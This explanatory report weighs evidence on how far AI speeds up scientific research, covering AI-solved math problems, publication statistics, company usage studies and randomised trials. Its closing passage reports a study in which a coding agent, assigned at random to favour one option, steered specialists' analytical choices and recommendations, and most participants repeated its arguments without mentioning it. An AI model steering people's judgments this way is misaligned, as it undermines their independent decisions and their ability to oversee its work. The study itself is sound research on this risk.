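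The test was small, and Vassilevska Williams already knew which old paper to attach. But it suggests that the AI persisted in applying people's idea to one more formula. It also weakens the old argument that 3SUM is hard because many people had tried to speed it up. A small community with little time can leave a promising approach unfinished for years.

### A limited stock of famous problems

The rate of 64 problems a year cannot last, because at most 68 of djbinder's 100 problems are still open, and at that rate they would run out in about 13 months. The rate will probably fall sooner unless the models improve quickly, because the last problems left will be those AI has failed to solve for longest.

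The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) expects good problems to become scarce, even though mathematicians can always ask new questions. He compares this to a shortage of drinking water in a country surrounded by sea. Anyone can ask for a very distant digit of pi, for example, but nobody would learn anything from the answer. A good problem is within reach of known techniques, yet hard enough that solving it reveals something new. Anderson, a professor at Ohio State University, makes a similar point about publishing such problems, calling an open problem list "a bullseye painted on your field."

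Solving famous problems also brings publicity, so AI companies had a reason to focus their best models and a lot of computing power on them. The October release included a proof that the zeta function, which governs how regularly prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a large region where nobody had been able to rule them out. OpenAI said this result did not come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it used far more than three hours of computing. Nobody can say how much research productivity rose without knowing the total effort. The success rate also depends on which problems are chosen. OpenAI's model solved 9 percent of the problems in the October batch, but the company had reported 45 percent in an earlier announcement.

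The models also drew on a very large body of human work. DePue's *Cited by AGI* counted 9,399 human authors among the 16,576 references in OpenAI's October papers. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his own, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant branch of mathematics. OpenAI's solutions used it on two problems that he thought could not be further apart. This is good evidence that the models can combine ideas across fields, but it doesn't show how well they would do if people supplied fewer new ideas.

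### Solved and understood

djbinder's count includes solved problems whether or not anyone understands the solutions. Bessis's *The fall of the theorem economy* opens with a line from the mathematician Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." By that standard, some of the AI papers are worth little so far. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) shared on Mastodon, Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to a favourite problem and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin".

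Reading is now the slow step. At one week per paper, one expert would need nearly 14 years to read the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release. Many experts can read at once, but few people are qualified to judge any one paper, and the zeta paper alone is 199 pages long.

The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release and said that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, disagrees, and compares the objection to G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught Ramanujan who had requested all those identities. András Juhász of the University of Oxford, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), argues that mathematicians should protect the human ability to understand mathematics, but that keeping problems unsolved to preserve a familiar way of working does not protect it. He adds that public knowledge grows whoever makes the discovery. Juhász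 fears for mathematicians' jobs, but says that many objections confuse that fear with the purpose of the subject.

Juhász and the critics agree that understanding matters but disagree about whether a proof that nobody yet understands is already a gain. The ETH and 3SUM results suggest that it can be, because specialists turned both into something people can study and, for 3SUM, proved more than the AI had. But those were among the year's most important results and attracted the field's leading experts, and hundreds of lesser results may never get that attention.

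### From theorem to use

Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, and the new exponents help show why. Lowering the APSP exponent from 3 to 2.9995 reduces the number of steps by a factor of n^0.0005, which means 0.7 percent fewer steps for a map of a million towns. The new method would be twice as fast only on a map with at least 2^2000 towns, a number with about 600 digits. These figures leave out fixed overhead, which is almost certainly much larger for the new method than for the old one.

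The refutation of ETH is even further from practical use. Szeider calculated how large an input must be before OpenAI's method differs from trying every setting of the variables. For the best version, the input needs 2^131071 variables or clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits, so on any input that fits into a computer's memory, the method is exhaustive search.

Leech and colleagues likewise see no practical use for the zeta result, because it makes certain algorithms reliable without random choices, and the versions that use random choices are already fast. Matrix multiplication has more obvious uses, but software still relies on the textbook method or relatives of Strassen's. The methods behind the exponent of 2.372 are too slow for any matrix used in practice because the constant factors in their running times are so large. The 9/4 method would be useful only if its constant factors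 were far smaller.

All of these results are only weeks or months old, and Juhász notes that people developed large parts of mathematics for its beauty and found practical applications for many of the results later. Aaronson expects that if mathematicians come to understand the new ideas in these papers, some of those ideas will lead to useful methods, even if the theorems never do.

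## Paper and citation counts across all of science

Unlike mathematics, most fields have no list of solved problems to count, so researchers compare many disciplines at once using bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications. Databases such as OpenAlex hold the titles, authors, dates, abstracts and references of hundreds of millions of papers, so anyone can work out how much each scientist publishes and who cites whom.

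The databases don't record failed experiments or the hours and money spent on each paper. They can also miss real gains, as with the AlphaFold 2 users who deposited many more protein structures but published hardly any more papers.

Publication databases don't record whether researchers used AI, so studies have to infer it. Some look for citations of a particular tool, as in the AlphaFold 2 studies. Others search titles and abstracts for AI methods, or search the prose for statistical traces of a language model. These approaches count different people as AI users. A search for AI methods would include a chemist who trains a neural network and writes up the results by hand. A search for language-model traces would miss that chemist but include a historian who only asked a chatbot to polish an abstract.

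### Scientists who use AI publish more

Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, chemistry, geology, materials science, medicine and physics (*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, *Nature*, January 2026). They left out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods themselves.

To find the papers that used AI, the team trained BERT, an early language model, using papers from eight AI journals and conferences as positive examples and a random 1 percent of the rest as negative ones. The team then used the trained model to help find more AI venues and trained it again on the larger set. The final model flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75 percent of the total.

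Twelve experts then labelled 1,320 papers, with three experts judging each one. Compared with their labels, the program had an F1 score of 0.875. This score combines precision P, the share of flagged papers that really use AI, with recall R, the share of real AI papers that the program flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A perfect program scores 1. If precision and recall are both 0.875, seven of every eight papers the program flags are AI papers, and it finds seven of every eight AI papers. That is good, but AI papers are so rare that if the program wrongly flagged just one ordinary paper in 500, about 82,000 of the 310,957 flagged papers would be mistakes. The program also misses any use of AI that the title and abstract don't mention.

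Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year and received 4.84 times more citations than those who did not. Junior scientists who used AI took an average of 7.33 years to first lead a project, compared with 8.70 for the others. The study treats the last author of a paper as its leader. Teams on AI papers had 1.33 fewer members on average, mostly because they had fewer junior scientists.

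### The range of topics

Hao and colleagues also tested whether AI papers cover a narrower range of topics than papers without AI. They used SPECTER 2.0, a language model trained on scientific papers, to turn each paper's title and abstract into 768 numbers that work like coordinates, so papers on similar topics lie close together. In each discipline, they drew 1,000 AI papers at random, found their average position and measured how far the farthest paper was from it, a distance they call the knowledge extent. They did the same for 1,000 papers without AI and repeated the procedure 1,000 times.

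The median knowledge extent of the AI papers was 4.63 percent smaller than that of non-AI papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields. AI papers clustered in topics with plentiful data, and a topic's funding and earlier impact made almost no difference to where they clustered.

Hao and colleagues write in their *Nature* abstract that AI adoption shrinks the range of research topics by 4.63 percent, but their measurement doesn't support a claim that strong. They compared AI papers with other papers. AI papers are less than 1 percent of the total, so they could not have narrowed science as a whole by nearly that much. AI papers also share vocabulary such as "neural network", so the measurement may understate how much their subjects differ.

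Their second measure, follow-on engagement, tracks how much scientists build on each other's work. If n papers cite the same original paper, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among them, and engagement is the share of pairs in which the later paper cites the earlier one. Ten papers make 45 pairs, so nine citations among them would give an engagement of 20 percent. Engagement was 22 percent lower among papers that cite an AI paper, which in this example would mean about seven citations instead of nine.

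Hao and colleagues conclude that AI concentrates scientists on popular topics, where they engage little with each other's work. But a useful method also attracts citations from unrelated subjects, and a dermatologist and an astronomer who cite the same image classifier have no reason to cite each other. Hao and colleagues' data fit this explanation of the low engagement, because papers that cite an AI paper spread 3.46 percent more widely than those that cite other papers. Low engagement is therefore weak evidence that science is narrowing.

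Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, used the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 to measure how much randomly chosen pairs of papers from the same year differed in their words and technical terms. In physics and mathematics, the average difference stayed flat. Computer science papers have become steadily more alike since 2015, but the trend began long before chatbots and has slowed slightly since 2021. Health and life science papers seemed to converge quickly after 2022, but most of the convergence disappeared when the team removed 105 stock phrases about licences, author roles and similar matters.

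This is good evidence against a large narrowing so far. A small one could go undetected, because two random papers have so little in common that the average difference between papers is always close to the maximum. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth* (2026) compared 83 subfields and found no clear link between how much a subfield had used AI and the change after 2022 in the breadth of the work it cites.

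The effect may also depend on the tool. Hill and Stein found that AlphaFold 2 moved basic research towards less-studied proteins. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes two theoretical models by Gans in which moderately capable AI encourages incremental work by making familiar problems easier to solve, while very capable AI encourages exploration.

### Threefold or 2.5 percent

The threefold gap in papers would measure a speed-up only if AI users would otherwise have published as much as everyone else. Suppose AI has no effect on anyone's output. Of 1,000 scientists, 800 publish one paper a year and 200, who run large laboratories, publish eight. Each paper has a 1 percent chance of using AI, and a scientist with at least one such paper counts as an AI user.

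After ten years, the chance of being an AI user is 9.6 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰) for a scientist with 10 papers and 55 percent (1 − 0.99⁸⁰) for a scientist with 80.

| | AI users | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists publishing 1 paper a year | 76 | 724 |
| Scientists publishing 8 papers a year | 110 | 90 |
| Average papers a year | 5.1 | 1.8 |

In a hypothetical case where AI has no effect on output, AI users still publish 2.9 times as many papers as the others, so a selection effect alone could produce a gap as large as the real one. Hao and colleagues found that the gap remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, and took this as a sign that AI itself contributes. It may, but scientists with similar early careers can still end up with very different budgets and teams. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

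Ampudia Vicente and Richardson made a stricter comparison, between AlphaFold 2 users and non-users with similar earlier careers, and found a 2.5 percent gain in papers. For a scientist who would otherwise publish four papers a year, that would mean one extra paper every ten years, whereas a threefold gain would mean 12 papers a year.

The two figures also cover different tools. AlphaFold 2 does one task for one group of sciences, while Hao and colleagues counted every AI method in six disciplines over 45 years. Under the bottleneck formula, a tool that speeds up a larger share of each project could raise output much more than AlphaFold 2 did. Language models are the obvious candidate because every project ends with writing.

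### Language models and the number of manuscripts

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They had GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and recorded which words became more or less common. They then used these patterns to estimate how much of each later abstract a language model had written.

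The team counted each scientist as adopting language models in the first month the program flagged one of their abstracts. It compared the change in their monthly output with that of similar scientists with no flagged abstracts. It left out the core AI fields, which were growing quickly anyway.

| Preprint server | Main fields | Gain in manuscripts, all adopters | Gain, scientists with Asian names at Asian institutions |
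|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | physics, mathematics, computing | 36.2 percent | 43.0 percent |
| bioRxiv | life sciences | 52.9 percent | 89.3 percent |
| SSRN | social sciences, law, humanities | 59.8 percent | 88.9 percent |

Scientists with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries had smaller gains, ranging from 23.7 percent on arXiv to 46.2 percent on SSRN. This makes sense if the models mainly save writing time, since writing in English takes non-native speakers longer. Names are a crude guide to someone's first language, though.

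Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that dating adoption from a scientist's first flagged paper produces a measured gain by itself. A scientist who posts more papers in a month has more chances of being flagged, so the first flag tends to fall in a busy month. The original analysis used the month before as its baseline, and that month is quieter on average because by definition it contains no flagged papers.

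Suppose the program flags each paper with probability p and output varies at random. Output in the month before the first flag then averages (1 − p) times the normal level. Output returns to normal in later months, so it seems to rise by a factor of 1/(1 − p). If the program flags 14.7 percent of papers, this false gain is about 17 percent.

To test this on real data, Renault and colleagues replaced the detector with a rule that flagged any abstract containing "data", "paper" or "find". The apparent gain was about 45 percent, compared with 43 percent with their copy of the real detector. They also ran the detector on papers from before ChatGPT existed and still found a gain of about 12 percent.

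Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues replied in August 2026 with *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*. They accept the flaw but find that it explains only part of the gain. Flagging papers at random, at the same rate as the detector, also produced an apparent gain, but the gain found with the detector was about 13 percent larger.

They also compared output in the first half of 2022 with output in the first half of 2024 for scientists flagged in 2023 as language model users. Output rose by 17 or 25 percent, depending on how strict the detector was, and the same test on data from before ChatGPT showed no rise. But this comparison has no control group, so any general growth in preprints would inflate the result. Another test used future adopters as the control group and found a gain of 7 percent, which the team considers a lower bound. They do not claim that language models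 caused any of these gains.

*The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) found a similarly small difference among projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Grants with strong signs of language model use led to about 5 percent more papers than grants with few signs, and most of the extra papers were not highly cited.

| Comparison | Tool | More papers |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists with AI papers against those without (Hao and colleagues) | any AI method | about 200 percent |
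| Adopters against non-adopters, dated by first flag (Kusumegi and colleagues, 2025) | language models | 36 to 60 percent |
| The same adopters in 2022 and 2024 (Kusumegi and colleagues, 2026) | language models | 17 to 25 percent |
| Adopters against a group that includes future adopters (Kusumegi and colleagues, 2026) | language models | 7 percent |
| NIH grants with high against low use (*The Rise of Large Language Models*) | language models | about 5 percent |
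| Matched users and non-users (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson) | AlphaFold 2 | 2.5 percent |

The estimates in the table cover different tools and periods, but they fall sharply once the comparison accounts for who adopts AI and when. A gain of 5 to 25 percent is a reasonable reading of the evidence on early language models. The preprint data end in June 2024, before models could run analyses or carry out long tasks on their own, so they are weak evidence about the models of 2026. Bekkerman and colleagues, whose data run to the end of 2025, found that the number of papers in computer science and physics grew faster after 2022 than before.

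### Writing style as a sign of quality

Busy editors may take sophisticated prose as a sign of careful research. Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether this sign is still reliable. They measured the complexity of each preprint's abstract by the length of its sentences and words, and used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as the measure of quality. Preprints with more complex abstracts were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of language model use, but less likely if they did.

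The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine learning conference in 2024. Some reviewers may have marked papers down because they recognised a chatbot's style. Either way, editors can no longer infer much about the research from polished writing.

Language models seem to have had a better effect on what scientists read. After Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened books there 26 percent more often, relative to people who came through Google. They also opened newer and less-cited papers. Scientists who adopted language models also began citing newer and less-cited work, which is further evidence against the idea that AI keeps steering scientists to the same famous papers.

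### Whether more papers slow progress

In their July 2025 essay *Could AI slow science*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI could slow science by increasing the number of papers. They note that publication rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress stayed constant or slowed by any available measure. Scientists can read only so many papers a year, so when thousands appear, they fall back on work that is already famous and are less likely to notice unusual ideas. Universities reward the number of papers, so scientists choose safe projects that are sure to yield some. AI makes papers easier to produce but doesn't give readers more time or change the rewards. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to adding lanes to a highway when the traffic is waiting at a toll booth.

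They also expect more errors. By their count, mistakes in using machine learning had already affected over 600 papers in 30 fields before generative AI. More than 400 papers on diagnosing Covid-19 with AI produced no tool that doctors could use.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on whether scientific progress has really slowed. They cite a study in which Park and colleagues call a paper disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on, and find that such papers make up a shrinking share of the total. But citation habits have changed over the decades, and AlphaFold does not count as disruptive by this measure. The Nobel prizes are separate evidence of a slowdown. In 1970, 90 percent of the prize-winning discoveries had been published in the previous 20 years, and by 2015 only half had, though committees may now take longer to recognise good work. Narayanan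 and Kapoor concede that every such measure has flaws, but think it is very clear that progress has declined relative to the money spent and the number of researchers.

Reviewers are under strain. *Let papers flow*, a blog post from May 2026, says that major AI conferences now handle tens of thousands of submissions. *When AI Meets Science* (2026), which covers 227 million works, reports that papers that use AI have higher retraction rates in some fields and regions. In the University of Amsterdam's *AI can help scientists publish less* (2026), Bertone argues that even a correct paper can slow science down if what readers learn from it isn't worth the time it takes. None of this measures how disruptive the work is, and nobody will be able to measure that for 2026 papers for years, because the measure depends on later citations. Bekkerman and colleagues found little sign that papers had become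 worse by 2025, but they measured features of the text and could not check whether the results were right.

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI can also speed up the reviewing of papers. Suppose everyone submits 20 percent more papers, so a scientist who used to write 12 reviews a year must now write 14 or 15. If software that checks calculations, code and references saves a sixth of the time on each review, the total time spent reviewing stays the same. Bertone thinks AI could strengthen the early stages of evaluation and help science rely less on counting papers, provided the incentives change. The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system* expresses doubt that faster tools will change those incentives.

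AI may also reduce how much work scientists need to publish. A reader commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, the authors' newsletter, points out that better predictions can replace many experiments. In the reader's example, raising the correlation between a test's results and the real outcome from 0.4 to 0.5 helps as much as running 40 times as many tests.

In 2026, AI helped settle 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics within six months, a counterexample to the idea that AI adds papers without adding breakthroughs. Many of the proofs could be easily verified in Lean. A new drug target or crystal, however, needs months or years of laboratory work before anyone knows whether the paper was right, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much harder to dismiss in those fields.

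## General-purpose assistants in everyday research

The companies that sell AI assistants have records of the requests scientists type while they work, which publication databases lack. In autumn 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a study of how scientists use its product, together with a survey. Each company has a stake in the results, and the scientists it surveyed were probably keener on AI than their colleagues. A few randomised trials avoid the second problem.

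### Hours saved, by scientists' own estimate

*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines about 15 million anonymised interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models and a survey of over 600 scientists. Google and Google DeepMind carried out the work with the research group MIT FutureTech. Nearly half of the scientists surveyed said they used AI every day, and they used specialised models about as often as coding assistants. Scientists used Gemini for general analysis, code and manuscripts, and specialised models for predictions and simulations in their own field.

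On average, the scientists thought AI saved them just under 7 hours a week, most of which they put back into research. If they work 40 hours, they now do what would otherwise take 47, or about 1.18 times as much work. But Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, notes that the team recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

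OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists who had joined a programme that gives researchers free access to ChatGPT. They sent 580,186 scientific messages between 20 August and 22 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). Software sorted the messages by activity, so nobody at OpenAI read them, but this also meant nobody could check the sorting by hand. Reading and learning made up 27.7 percent of the average scientist's messages and writing 26.9 percent. Only 0.4 percent asked ChatGPT to carry out a whole piece of research by itself.

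Of these scientists, 251 also answered a survey. They estimated that the same work, done equally well, would take 1.9 times as long without AI. For coding they estimated almost three times as long, and for developing ideas twice as long, according to 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, a report for China Science Daily.

If that held for a whole 40-hour week, the same work would take 76 hours without AI, a saving of 36 hours compared with Google's 7 hours. But OpenAI averaged estimates for eight kinds of research work, while Google's figure covers a whole week, which also includes teaching, meetings and experiments that a chatbot barely helps with.

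Both figures also depend on scientists' estimates of how long work would have taken without AI. A researcher who asks for four versions of a chart may count the hours needed to draw all four by hand, even though they would have drawn only one without AI. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville told reporters that people are poor judges of their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse.

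OpenAI's most quoted result is a forecast, which is even further from a measurement. The survey asked scientists to imagine an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI, and 97.6 percent thought AI would bring it sooner. EconoTimes points out that these scientists had applied for more access to ChatGPT and then chosen to answer questions about it.

### Untested hypotheses and time spent checking

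By OpenAI's count, 68 percent of the scientists sent ChatGPT at least three messages to develop research ideas. According to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), scientists asked ChatGPT to improve an idea they already had in about 36 percent of these messages, brought a specific problem in about 35 percent, and asked it to propose the research question in about 23 percent. Liao told reporters that nobody yet knows how many of these ideas end up in papers.

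More ideas help only if someone can test them. Hall reports that in the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, about 44 percent of scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Forty-one percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

If a laboratory thinks of two hypotheses a month and can test two, an assistant that helps it think of four doesn't increase the number it can test. The laboratory gains only if it picks better hypotheses to test. Choosing the best two of four could help a lot where some ideas are far more promising than others and scientists can tell which. But Codreanu and colleagues also found that scientists reported a shift towards safer questions, which would leave fewer outstanding ones to choose from.

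Scientists spend part of the time they save with AI checking its output. Codreanu told Hall that of the scientists who save time with AI, 89 percent spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. In OpenAI's survey, about 45 percent said that having to check or correct answers limited ChatGPT's value. The message records are consistent with this, since after about a third of requests the scientist asked for clarification, a check or a revision.

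Checking AI output takes the most work in laboratory fields. To check a predicted protein function, for example, a biologist has to make the protein and test it in a living system.

### What scientists use Claude for

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers 207,049 research sessions with its Claude models, 128,914 in the chat products and 78,135 in Claude Code, a coding agent (a program that writes and runs code by itself and corrects it when it fails). 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a detailed Chinese article written in an excited tone, reports that the team divided science into 7,262 tasks across 34 disciplines. The team then compared how often scientists used Claude for each task with how much time they normally spend on it, and surveyed 528 researchers.

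Data analysis takes 27.6 percent of scientists' time and made up 48.1 percent of research sessions on Claude Code. Data collection takes 28.6 percent of their time but made up only 11.5 percent of chat sessions. Developing ideas and hypotheses takes 7.1 percent of their time and made up 2.1 percent of Claude Code sessions. The surveyed researchers ranked ideas first in importance and data collection second. They use Claude where it already works well, as *AI for Scientific Discovery* (Business Science Daily, 2026) also stresses, and use it less for the hardest parts of their work.

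One reason is how companies train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that pass an automatic check. According to 新智元, Anthropic found a correlation of 0.78 between how well AI does a research task and how well the task suits this kind of training. Statistical tests and charts suit it, but interviewing people and purifying a mixture do not.

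Use is also very uneven between disciplines. Computer scientists are 4.3 percent of the world's researchers but account for 32.7 percent of research sessions on Claude Code. Specialists in AI and machine learning are 1.2 percent of researchers and account for 15.2 percent of sessions.

### Anthropic's scenarios

Anthropic also estimated how much more research scientists could do if everyone used AI fully. The steps, as 新智元 describes them, were these:

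1. The team scored how well AI can do each task by comparing tasks in pairs, much as chess ratings compare players.
2. It defined five levels of AI involvement, from none to full automation, in which AI takes over 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the human hours. It gave each task a level according to its score.
3. It added up the hours for each discipline. AI could take over 27 to 52 percent of them, with a median of 38 percent.
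4. It priced a researcher at $95 an hour and an AI agent at $30. An agent needs 0.2 hours to replace one human hour, so $6 of AI does $95 worth of work.
5. It assumed that scientists use the savings for more research, including the steps that AI cannot help with, which then limit the total.

A rough calculation gives almost the same results as Anthropic's. If AI takes over 27 percent of the hours, an average hour of research costs 0.73 × $95 + 0.27 × $6, or about $71, so the same budget buys 1.34 times as much research. At 52 percent, an hour costs about $49 and the budget buys 1.95 times as much. Anthropic's figures range from 1.35 for the arts to 2.02 for statistics.

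| Scenario | Computer science | Statistics | Laboratory fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present abilities, used by everyone | 1.96 times | 2.02 times | 1.41 times (chemistry) |
| AI automates three quarters of non-physical work | about 8 times | about 7 times | 2 to 3 times |
| AI automates all non-physical work | 15 to 16 times | 15 to 16 times | 3 to 4 times |

The ceiling of 16 is the ratio of the two prices ($95 / $6 = 15.8). If the price of AI halved, the ceiling would double. It therefore depends on a guess about how much an agent that can do everything will cost and how fast it will work, and nobody can observe either today.

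In agriculture, biomedicine, chemistry and materials science, physical work takes 38 to 41 percent of the hours. Benjamin Jones, who modelled research as a harmonic mean of many tasks, is a lead author of Anthropic's report, and his earlier model reproduces the laboratory figures well. If p is the share of physical work and c the cost of AI relative to a person, output rises by a factor of

1 / (p + (1 − p)√c)².

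The square root appears because the laboratory moves its spending towards the steps that are still expensive. With p = 0.4 and c = 6/95, the factor is 3.3. Halving the price of AI raises it only to 3.9, and free AI would raise it to 6.25. In a field with no physical work, halving the price doubles the gain, so cheaper AI would widen the gap between fields with and without physical work.

These are scenarios, not counts of papers or discoveries. Even the lowest row assumes that every scientist uses AI wherever it can help, which the usage records contradict. All three also assume that twice as much research is worth twice as much, although two teams may make the same discovery and readers have limited time. However, the model also assumes that the physical steps will never get faster, which could make its estimates too low. There are only opinions on how soon the upper scenarios could apply.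 In Anthropic's survey, 38 percent of the researchers thought AI already matched the best people at data analysis, and 94 percent expected it to by 2030. Forty percent expected it to complete whole projects alone by then.

### Laboratories run by AI

If robots could do much of the physical work in laboratory fields, the maximum gain in output would be higher. In Jones's formula, automating all the other work would raise output 3.3 times. If robots also did half of the physical work at a tenth of the cost, output would rise 5.8 times.

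James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, has built systems in which language models and specialised models do research, including automated laboratories that exist only as software. Zou told Hall that physical automated laboratories are still limited in the experiments they can do, "mostly some chemistry experiments", and that work with animals is much harder. Physical laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive, and robots that handle real materials raise safety questions that software does not. Simulations could replace some experiments, but there is less data for training models of more complex ones.

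Faster experiments can also shift the bottleneck to interpreting the results. This happened at A-Lab, the robotic laboratory at Berkeley, where the software misidentified many of the products.

### Randomised trials

Few experiments have tested whether assistants speed up real research, and the oldest models did worst. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices in a real laboratory to work with or without mid-2025 language models. The models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

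The best test of coding agents, a newer tool, began in March 2026, when Anthropic recruited social scientists who work with quantitative data. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports the first survey, with 1,260 respondents. Eighty-one percent had used AI in their research, but only 20 percent used a coding agent more than once a week. In the previous six months, those frequent users had started about 10 percent more projects and posted about 75 percent more working papers than others in the same discipline and career stage, but they had not submitted more papers to journals.

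Anthropic warned that early users may already have been more productive, so it tested Claude Code by giving it to randomly chosen researchers. *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the results, and *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (Faisal, 2026) adds details of the design. Of 1,208 eligible researchers in the United States and Canada, 248 already used coding agents, and Anthropic followed them separately. It randomly chose 400 of the other 960 to receive two months of its Claude Max subscription, which includes Claude Code and was worth about $200. The remaining 560 were the control group. Anthropic surveyed everyone at the start, after three months and after six, and about four fifths of each group completed the last survey.

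The researchers with free access started 14 percent more empirical projects than the control group. They submitted or posted 3.5 percent more papers, with a confidence interval from 6.4 percent fewer to 14.5 percent more, so the difference could easily be zero. Claude Opus 5.5 graded the papers on six aspects of quality and scored the two groups about the same. It may not be the best judge of work that its own company's tools helped to write, but there is no obvious reason it would score the treated group too low.

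The trial also measured how misleading a simple comparison of users and non-users would have been.

| | Early adopters, compared with non-adopters | Researchers given free access, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Projects started | 24 percent more | 14 percent more |
| Papers | 27 percent more posted | 3.5 percent more posted or submitted, could be zero |
| Quality score | 0.28 standard deviations higher | about the same |

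Experience may explain some of the gap, because the early adopters had used coding agents for longer and without a two-month limit. But one would expect a selection effect this large, based on the paper counts across all of science.

The 14 percent probably underestimates the effect of regular use. It averages over everyone who received the offer, including people who hardly used the tool. The control group could use AI too, and the treated group used it only somewhat more. For analysis, 42 percent of the treated group used AI, compared with 35 percent of the control group. The gaps were not much larger for data cleaning (34 against 25 percent) and for testing whether a result holds up under other assumptions (39 against 28 percent). In the control group, 14 percent paid for Claude Max, compared with 31 percent of the treated group once their free months ended. Among all the researchers surveyed,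 regular use of coding agents doubled to 40 percent between March and October.

Other features of the study could push the estimate up. Participants reported their own output and knew what they had received. A recruitment notice from MIT, apparently for the same study, told them that half would be offered Claude Code and that Anthropic had donated the accounts. People who have just been given a research tool might try harder to start something with it, or remember more of what they started.

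### Why more projects did not mean more papers

The first survey's figures imply that researchers without coding agents each started an average of about two and a half projects in six months and posted about two thirds of a working paper. Some papers go straight to a journal instead, but many projects must stall or be abandoned. A 14 percent rise in starts is about one extra project for every three researchers, who were already starting more than they could finish.

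Coding agents help most at the start of an empirical project. An agent can download a dataset, clean it and produce a first result in an afternoon, and the effort this took used to be a reason to abandon an idea early. Finishing a project still requires deciding what the result means, getting comments from co-authors and seminar audiences, and a lot of rewriting. In OpenAI's survey, 51.8 percent of scientists named limited time or staff among the main constraints on their work, and 43.8 percent named funding. A researcher who truthfully reports saving seven hours could use them to start a new project and publish no more than before.

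The time limit also hides some effects more than others. Suppose a department starts one project a month, and each project takes four months of data collection, four of analysis and four of writing. In March, with twelve projects under way and six due to finish by September, the department receives a tool that speeds up the analysis.

| Analysis now takes | Papers finished from March to September | Change |
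|---|---|---|
| 4 months (no tool) | 6 | none |
| 3 months | 6.7 | 11 percent more |
| 2 months | 8 | 33 percent more |
| No time at all | 10 | 67 percent more |

Every extra paper in the table comes from a project already under way in March. A project begun after that cannot be finished by September, even with instant analysis, because the other two stages take eight months. So six months is too short to show whether the 14 percent increase in project starts will lead to more papers, but long enough to show whether a tool gets existing projects finished much sooner. In this example, the top of Anthropic's confidence interval, 14.5 percent more papers, would mean cutting analysis from four months to about 2.8.

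That makes a large effect on unfinished work unlikely for the average researcher who received the offer. It is weaker evidence about researchers who use a coding agent every day, because most of the treated group had free access for only two of the six months. The trial could also have missed a moderate gain. If the true rise in papers had been 14 percent, the same as the rise in projects started, a study with this much uncertainty would still have had about a one in four chance of finding no significant rise. Another survey of the same people in autumn 2027 would settle much of this, because by then the extra projects should either have become papers or been abandoned.

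### Who checks the assistant

Scientists who spend less time on analysis may also know less about how it was done. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran a randomised trial in which 50 specialists in causal analysis used an AI coding agent to study a dataset and recommend whether to continue a policy. At four points in the analysis, and again for the recommendation, each specialist chose between two options that an expert could defend. Without the participants' knowledge, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour.

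Participants followed the agent on 86 percent of the analytical choices, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Knowing only which way the agent leaned, one could predict 82 percent of the final recommendations, compared with 61 percent by always guessing the more common recommendation. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent.

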